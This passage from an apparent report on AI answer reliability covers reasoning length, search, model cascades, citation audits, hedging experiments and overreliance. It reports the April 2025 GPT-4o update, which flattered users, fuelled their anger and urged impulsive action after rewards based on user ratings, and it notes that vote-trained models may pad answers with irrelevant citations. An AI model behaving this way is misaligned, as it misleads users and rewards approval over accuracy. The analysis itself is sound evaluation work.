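The first two rows come from *HalluWorld* (2026) and compare no reasoning with the highest setting tested. The third is from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), in which the change was smaller than the margin of error and rewording the instructions had a larger effect. The last is from Artificial Analysis and covers only Fable 5.2's top three settings. A developer who shortens reasoning may therefore lose little on factual questions but could lose a lot on problems that the model has to work out.

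### Searches and repeated answers

When a model lacks a fact, searching is more promising than thinking longer, though it also adds time and cost. Jung and Gonen informally observed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained on invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. In the Minecraft tests described earlier, fetching documents once greatly improved abstention, but allowing further searches undid some of the gain.

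Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report a much larger effect in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They asked models to predict how much confidence climate scientists had expressed in statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it. However, the reports print the confidence rating directly after each statement, so the model may have just looked up the answer. The task also tests knowledge of experts' confidence, which is different from a model's confidence in its own answers.

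Limiting searches also limits the sources a system can show. The experiments on model size, compression and reasoning length provide no evidence about sourcing, because the models answered without searching.

Estimating uncertainty by repeating a question has a more predictable cost. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, with two answers and a comparison, needs three calls instead of one. With GPT-5 on SimpleQA, it used about seven extra calls for each wrong answer it removed. The model can generate the two answers in parallel, so if each takes four seconds and the comparison takes two, the user waits six seconds instead of four.

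More samples give a finer estimate, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a model would give the same answer 80% of the time if asked again and again. The typical error in estimating that share from n samples is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The error is about 18 percentage points with 5 samples and 9 points with 20, so halving it takes four times as much computation. Even a perfect estimate would measure only the model's consistency, not whether its answers are right.

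Extra model calls can still be worth the cost. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that voting across repeated answers significantly improved calibration on problems with several solutions. Mei and colleagues used one additional call, in which a fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in the first copy's reasoning and gave a new confidence rating. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Asking a model to include a confidence rating in its original answer is far cheaper because it adds only a few tokens. A company with a strict limit on cost per query will probably choose this option regardless of how well calibrated the rating is.

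### Using confidence to save money

Good confidence estimates can also pay for themselves. In a cascade, a cheap model answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the question to a more expensive one. If the small model costs 1 cent, the large one costs 10 and the small model passes on 30% of questions, the average cost is

1 + 0.30 × 10 = 4 cents

Sending everything to the large model would cost 10 cents. The cascade is cheaper as long as the small model forwards fewer than 90% of questions.

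The number of right answers the company gives up depends on which questions the small model keeps. Here is an invented set of 1,000 questions, grouped by how confident the small model should be.

| Appropriate confidence | Questions | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 665 | 686 |
| Medium | 200 | 100 | 170 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 70 |

A small model with reliable confidence keeps the first group and passes the other two on. An overconfident one also keeps the middle group, where it is right only half the time.

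| Design | Average cost | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 10 cents | 926 | 74 |
| Cascade with reliable confidence | 4 cents | 905 | 95 |
| Cascade with an overconfident small model | 2 cents | 835 | 165 |
| Small model only | 1 cent | 795 | 205 |

When its confidence estimates are reliable, the cascade cuts the cost by 60% and gives only 21 fewer right answers. Overconfidence halves the remaining cost but adds 70 mistakes. A manager who tracks only cost and speed would see an improvement, although the company saves just 29 cents for each additional mistake.

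Raising the threshold would correct uniform overconfidence, but it wouldn't help if the small model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model would in effect send a random 30% of questions to the larger one. That cascade would cost 4 cents and get about 834 questions right, no more than the overconfident cascade, which costs half as much.

Some users also wait longer than the average. If the small model takes one second and the large one eight, the average is 3.4 seconds, but users with difficult questions wait nine, one second longer than if their questions had gone straight to the large model. A company could cut that wait by lowering the threshold, but this would have the same effect as overconfidence. The large model may be unsure too, so a cascade still needs a rule for when to abstain.

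### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 had to estimate a question's difficulty before any model answered it, so it could not check the confidence of an answer, as a cascade can. According to Fortune (2025), the head of one AI company traced the idea of combining models in this way to around 2018.

The router had problems from the start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the automatic switching had made GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times (The Decoder, 2025). Some users found the router's choices opaque, and The Decoder also described suspicions that OpenAI was steering expensive requests to cheaper models.

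OpenAI withdrew automatic switching for free and Go users, according to its release note of 11 December 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model. WIRED's *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) describes Instant as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5.2 to run. Paying customers could still turn on automatic switching, according to a March 2026 notice reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

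The decision is well documented, but the claim that slow answers had reduced daily use still depends on the anonymous source in The Decoder's report. Long waits and poor routing happened at the same time, so even a real fall in daily users wouldn't show how much the waits had contributed. It also wouldn't show whether people on the free plan now receive more false answers.

### The case for a fast answer

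OpenAI's explanation is that these users preferred standard chat. This is plausible, since very few free users had used reasoning models before the router arrived. But some may not have known about these models, and the rise in use under the router suggests that many people use whichever model they are given.

Speed matters even to users who care a great deal about accuracy. A quick reply leaves them time to ask a follow-up question or check another source, and lets them correct a misunderstanding sooner. Many requests, such as rewording an email, don't need long reasoning.

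Whether a slower, more accurate model is worth the wait depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the slower model reduces the chance of a mistake from 20% to 10% but takes two minutes longer. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the wait costs $1, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $10.

A switch lets users choose between fast and slow modes, but to choose well they need to know how likely the fast answer is to be wrong. Someone who gets a fluent reply in two seconds has little reason to ask for a slower one unless the reply is marked as uncertain.

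## Helping users assess sources

Users who doubt a quick reply can ask for a slower one, or they can check where the answer came from. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether a supplement improves sleep, and it replies that trials show it does, with a link. To decide how far to rely on this, the user needs to work out:

- where the claim comes from
- whether the source supports it
- how trustworthy the source is
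- whether other sources disagree

A link shows users at most where a claim comes from. If the claim is that a supplement works, the link may lead to the manufacturer's website or to a trial of a different supplement, and users won't learn from it that three later trials found no effect. But links are easy to add and count, while better measures take more work, so designers can end up using the number of links as a proxy for how well a system helps people assess sources.

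| Measure | How to collect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | A program counts them | Whether they have anything to do with the answer |
| Working links | A program opens each one | Whether the page supports the claim |
| Citation recall and precision | A person or a language model compares each claim with the cited page | Whether the page is right |
| Source quality | Somebody who knows the subject judges each source | Whether the user notices a bad one |
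| Users' judgement | Researchers show people right and wrong claims and record which ones they accept | How the same people behave outside the experiment |

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two measures in the third row:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need support

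citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

They required support for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones, and excluded only things like questions to the user. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the citations together support the whole statement and no single citation does.

Here is an invented answer about a bridge, with four statements and five citations.

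| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | Page A gives the date; page B is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 500 metres long and has six lanes | Page C gives the length; page D gives the lanes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Engineers strengthened it in 1998 | Page E describes the work but dates it to 2003 | No | 0 of 1 |
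| It is the busiest bridge in the county | No citation | No | – |

Recall is 2 out of 4 (50%), and precision is 3 out of 5 (60%). Liu and colleagues also combine the two into a single score, their harmonic mean, which is 55% here.

Either measure is easy to raise on its own. A system that attached a hundred pages to every statement would probably have high recall and very low precision. One that cited only page A would have perfect precision and a recall of 25%. Copying sentences from the cited pages raises both measures, whether or not the sentences answer the question. A statement can also score well on both measures and still be false because the page it cites is wrong.

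### Citation count as a proxy

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether people prefer answers with more citations. They added a section for models that search the web to Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard described earlier. Between March and May 2025, 11,650 people from 136 countries used the new section and cast more than 12,000 votes comparing pairs of anonymous answers.

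The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which uses votes between pairs to estimate a strength score for each competitor, and included differences between the two answers in each pair as predictors. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched and differ by one unit on the study's normalised scale, the answer with more citations has about a 55% chance of winning.

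They then had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones 0.27. Both correspond to roughly a 57% chance of winning, so voters favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though there may have been too few to detect one.

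Citation count therefore predicts votes, but the votes don't measure whether the citations are good. A developer who trained a model on these votes would reward it almost as much for an irrelevant link as for a useful one. The model could plausibly learn to supply thirty citations, like the system in the earlier example.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and other factors could explain part of the link between citation count and wins. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations. One model won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved a lot of web material and 57.6% when it retrieved less, so voters may have been rewarding better research that also came with more links. The three models with the highest win rates were all reasoning models, which tended to cite fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning, so voters clearly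 respond to more than citation count.

The votes are also a weak guide to source quality. Answers that cited social media or community sites such as Substack did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When the researchers read some of the losing answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events, so the voters may have been right in those cases.

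### Audits of search tools and news answers

Auditors check citations directly instead of relying on users' preferences. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues asked each of four search products 1,450 questions, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
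| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (citation precision). YouChat's citations supported only about one statement in nine, yet the annotators rated its answers the most useful. Citation precision and perceived usefulness had a very strong negative correlation (−0.96), but this is based on only four systems.

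Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains it. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, which its citations supported but which didn't answer the question. These figures are old, so they are weak evidence about today's products.

Two years later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested AI search tools on an easier task and got worse results. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published them in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, 1,600 queries in all. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first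 three results.

The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited a URL that led to an error page. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page, which would pass an automatic check but leave the user to find the article.

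Tools also cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News, so a reader could find the text and still be misled about who originally published it. People use the publisher's name as a reason to believe an answer. CJR quotes a BBC warning that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

The Tow Center's researchers acknowledge that most people don't use these tools to identify an article from an excerpt. They also ran each query only once, and some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. Blocking can explain why a tool failed to find an article, but it doesn't justify inventing a web address.

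*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) reports a more international audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, who worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 news questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

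| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the total. Without it, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems would be about 18%.

The number of links is a poor measure of how well an answer is supported. Perplexity listed 19 web addresses under an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

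Source quality is a separate problem from citation precision, because a citation to a blog can have perfect precision if the blog contains the claim. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity presented satire as fact. Yle complained that assistants present social media posts and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that some deserve more trust.

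The broadcasters have an interest in these results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work and more prominent links to it. Their prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do. But they also reported that, in the BBC's part of the tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the earlier round had used paid versions of three of the assistants.

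Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from 2026, is the first report of a regular audit by the British fact-checking charity. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. They scored each answer on five criteria:

- factual accuracy
- transparency, which includes citing good sources and admitting uncertainty
- timeliness
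- consistency from day to day and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on political questions

Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and they sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. Repeating the questions daily improves on the Tow Center's single run, because answers can change overnight and a single run may fall on a day when they are right.

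### Checking citations against the full text

A user can spot a broken link, but a real page that doesn't contain the claim is much harder to notice. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a benchmark to detect this, with 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, academic research and programming. In the first three subjects, the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. A second language model then asks two follow-up questions, and an automatic judge checks a sample of the claims:

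1. It extracts each claim and its citation.
2. It searches for the source and fetches the full text, including PDF files.
3. It picks out the most relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the passages support the claim.

The claim fails if either check in the last step fails. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, but the paper requires the test's questions to have answers that don't change over time.

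The table gives the failure rates for the research questions.

| | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search nearly eliminated wrong references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support. Part of the cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A developer who tracked only wrong references would think GPT-5.2's problem was almost solved.

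Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two models with search comes from the sources they chose. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited research papers more often. If they are right, a developer could raise citation precision by steering a system towards encyclopedias, even when the original research would serve users better. Precision is a much better proxy than the number of links, but optimising it alone could still make the sources worse.

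Search lowered the average failure rate across all four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. But it slightly raised GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

These rates don't describe everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of the research questions come from papers with few citations. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested. The benchmark also counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination even if the claim is true.

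The judge isn't perfect either. In a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Checking the sample took the annotators around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. A user would need several minutes per claim to be equally thorough.

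### One answer or several sources

Hardly anybody will spend that long on a chatbot's reply. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, two academics who have criticised the use of language models for search since 2022, argue that the form of the reply makes matters worse. In a passage that CJR quotes, they write that such models "take away transparency and user agency", and that typical users may leave ungrounded answers unchecked. The argument goes roughly like this:

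1. An ordinary search lists several pages and shows who published each one.
2. Comparing the pages helps a reader judge them and find out where they disagree.
3. A system that writes a single answer chooses the sources and settles the disagreements before the reader sees anything.
4. The reader therefore loses much of what they would need to judge the answer.

A search for the sleep supplement might list a shop, a hospital, a forum and a review of the trials. The sentence "It may help some people sleep" could come from any of them. Full Fact's finding about the parts of the United Kingdom is a real example of this problem. Someone who saw two official pages with different rules would at least know to ask which applied to them.

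According to *Revealed*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. The institute worries that relying heavily on some outlets may narrow the views people encounter without their knowledge. Someone reading one answer at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

Adding links to an answer lets readers compare sources again, but only if they open them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure the share of answers that users check. If that quarter opened a link in one out of five answers, nobody else opened any, and everyone asked equally often, users would check about 5% of answers.

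Defenders of AI search can reply that losing the chance to compare sources matters little because few people do it, and that most users would be better off with a summary that a person or program had already checked. Even with a list of results, a reader may open only the first.

The evidence on clicks doesn't wholly favour this reply. IPPR also reports that Google users are almost half as likely to click on a news link when an AI summary appears above the results. This suggests that the summary is part of the reason people don't click, which is close to what Shah and Bender feared. But the figure doesn't separate readers who got a good answer and needed nothing more from readers who accepted a bad one. Summaries may also appear more often for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway.

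Measuring what people learn is a better test than counting their clicks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared chatbots with ordinary internet search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). The researchers measured participants' belief in true and false statements before and after they researched political issues. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

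That is good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave people worse informed than search does. It doesn't show that people judged the sources well, because someone who believes everything a mostly accurate chatbot says will also end up better informed. The reply also depends on somebody having checked the summary. The audits found many claims that a check would have caught, but checking every answer adds time and cost.

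To find out whether a design helps people assess claims, researchers have to include some wrong claims and check whether people reject them, as experiments on overreliance do. They also need to score responses to right and wrong claims separately.

| | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims rejected | Total judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
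| Reader who checks sources | 78 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 86 |

The reader who checks nothing has the better total. The careful reader avoids believing eight wrong claims but rejects 12 right ones, so checking gives the better result only if believing a wrong claim does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A design that shows the supporting passage next to each claim, for example, should help the careful reader reject fewer right claims.

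## What users rate highly and what helps them decide

Showing a supporting passage next to each claim may help people decide but also annoy them. A product team can easily confuse what users rate highly, what keeps them returning and what improves their decisions. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether to repair an old car or replace it. Here are results for three invented designs.

| Design | Average rating (out of 5) | Return within a week | Make the better choice |
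|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with whatever the user already favours | 4.6 | 40 | 55 |
| Gives a confident answer but leaves out running costs | 4.2 | 65 | 65 |
| Gives an answer, marks the doubtful part and suggests what to ask a mechanic | 3.9 | 45 | 80 |

The agreeable design gets the best ratings because people like to hear that they were right. The incomplete design brings the most people back, partly because they still need to ask about running costs. The third design sends people to a mechanic, which is a nuisance, but its users make the best choices. A team would release a different design depending on which column it used to decide.

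Ratings are a proxy for usefulness, and they work best when users can see that an answer failed. A programmer whose code won't run will press thumbs-down. Someone who was advised to replace a car that needed only a cheap repair may never find out, and will have rated the answer long before paying for the new car. Return visits are also a proxy, but they reflect habit, a lack of alternatives and problems that the first visit didn't solve as well. Few products measure users' decisions, because that requires knowing the right choice and observing what people chose.

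### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, the company had several kinds of evidence.

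| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users | They seemed to like it |
| Experts' hands-on impressions | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use, so they cover the first two columns of the car example but not the third. The testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in the A/B tests. It later called this the wrong decision.

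The update had also trained the model on this kind of feedback, by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For illustration, suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.62. If they make up more than 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, even though the main reward and the users still rate each reply the same. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

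On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen in early use, including users' feedback. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped expose the problem as well as cause it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people discover their mistakes later, but it still measures satisfaction rather than how well the model helps people decide.

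The company announced several changes to how it reviews updates:

- problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality can block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- the release process includes tests for sycophancy
- hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision
- some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations

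The first change matters most for the goals discussed here. Before that change, OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

Both explanations come from the company and contain no test results, so outsiders can't check how well the A/B test had gone or how uneasy the testers were. Siding with the testers is also easier in hindsight, because they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. If testers say that most new versions feel slightly off, always deferring to them would block many good updates. A specific test for sycophancy would have given the testers firmer evidence.

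### A preferred tool and a worse decision

The GPT-4o episode provides no measure of users' decisions, but an experiment on search does. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose a car for a delivery business from each of five pairs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. About half the participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

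| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, four easy pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, difficult pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Participants greatly preferred the language model and finished in half the time, with no significant loss of accuracy on the easy pairs. On the difficult pair, the model gave a wrong answer to 27 of its 51 users, and all 27 chose the wrong car without searching again. The two groups gave similar ratings for reliability, which suggests that the people the model misled didn't realize its answer was wrong.

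This is a fair argument for direct answers and also a warning about them. The tool's users had good reason to prefer it, because four times out of five it saved them time without any downside. But their ratings couldn't reflect errors they hadn't noticed.

A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested whether marking doubtful figures would help. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked the more probable figures in green. Most of the improvement came from people who searched again after seeing red highlighting. Among participants with highlighting who first asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 made a useful follow-up search on the difficult pair, compared with 5 of 24 when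 the answer was right.

The set-up was close to ideal for highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the difficult pair, so red marks appeared mostly on real errors, and a second search would usually correct them. In a real product, some errors would go unmarked and some follow-up searches would fail.

Users rated the experience 4.2 on average without highlighting, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both colours. These differences could be due to chance, but a team that relied on ratings would have had no reason to add highlighting, even though it doubled the share of right choices on the difficult pair.

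### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Researchers can calculate all three from a two-by-two table. The figures below are from *I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), scaled to 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

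| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives the same answer | 88.5 | 67.0 |
| Person gives the opposite answer | 11.5 | 33.0 |

Overreliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = 67.0 / 100 = 67%

Underreliance = right answers rejected / all right answers = 11.5 / 100 = 11.5%

Each rate has its own denominator, so neither changes just because the system is right more often. An evaluator needs both rates, because the reader in the earlier example who accepted every claim has an underreliance rate of 0% but an overreliance rate of 100%.

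People can agree with a system without relying on it, because they may reach the same answer by themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore included a group who never saw the system. On the questions the system got wrong, 35.3% of that group's answers still matched the system's. Seeing the system's answer thus accounts for about 32 of the 67 percentage points of agreement.

### Does "I'm not sure" help?

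In the experiment, 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three of the four groups also saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw the replies without hedges. For the other two, half of the replies began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

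| | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points compared with no hedges, but made them less keen to use the system. General hedges had no significant effect on either. Unsurprisingly, since the system was wrong half the time, people without it answered most accurately. They also took less time per question (1.57 minutes, against 2.13 for the group that saw no hedges).

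Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged replies within each group. The rates below follow from their accuracy figures, which come from an exploratory analysis.

| | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| General group, reply without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| General group, reply with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |

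Both kinds of hedge reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about the answer and could only make people more suspicious in general. The net effect on decisions therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge prevented 8.4 mistakes per 100 wrong replies and caused 3.0 per 100 right ones. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate system, random hedging would improve decisions only if the system was wrong more than about 26% of the time. For general hedges, the figure is about 43%.

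Hedges work much better when they fall on actual errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026) tested the extreme case by hedging every wrong contribution to a shared task and no right ones. People still accepted 34% of the wrong contributions despite the hedges, down from 59%, while acceptance of right ones hardly changed (79% to 74%, which could be chance). These results are an upper limit on the benefit, because no real system can detect its errors perfectly.

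### What readers infer from an answer

If a model has useful information about its own errors, its ordinary wording often doesn't convey it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, in experiments with 301 participants. They measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

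The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a small version of GPT-4o (0.5 is chance). People who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they overestimated how often the models were right. Everyday users might overestimate by less, because the study used questions from across the whole range of model confidence, which meant the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

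In a second set of experiments, the explanations varied in confidence and length. Readers trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (typically 115 words against 34 for GPT-3.5). The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who rewards thorough-looking answers may therefore raise users' trust without giving them better reason for it.

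Small changes in wording can also matter. Zhou and colleagues, whose work on reward models was discussed earlier, used a trivia task to measure how an answer's opening phrase affected how often people relied on it.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
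| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Reliance differed by 16 points between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", although few people could say how the two phrases differ. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the gap may amount to four people. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for the small sample to explain.

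Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used only the existing responses in which a participant had happened to see matching wording. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

This is because most participants had no better information than the model's answer. They chose that answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Telling people that an answer is doubtful improves their decision only if they can check it, ask somebody else or delay the decision. Participants in the car experiment could search again.

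### Where to show the doubt

A single warning doesn't tell users which part of a long answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of being more or less specific. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The other groups saw the same replies with one of these additions:

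- a single uncertainty score for the whole reply
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker for those the model had found less probable

Shading individual words made people agree with the system more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The reasoning diagram also led people to do fewer internet searches and open fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

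A page of mostly unshaded words may look trustworthy, and a diagram with scores may feel like a check that somebody has already done, but the experiment didn't establish the cause. The displays also differed in both how they estimated uncertainty and how much detail they showed, so their effects can't be separated. Villavicencio and colleagues kept replies in which the model was confidently wrong, so poor uncertainty estimates could explain why accuracy didn't improve. Microsoft sensibly advises designers to test measures against overreliance with a product's actual users, because such measures can backfire.

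### When the most accurate model is not the best partner

Even a person who knows exactly how confident a model is has to decide whether checking its answer is worth the effort. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) expresses this decision as a formula in which the person either accepts the system's recommendation or works out the answer alone.

| | Right | Wrong |
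|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Work it out alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

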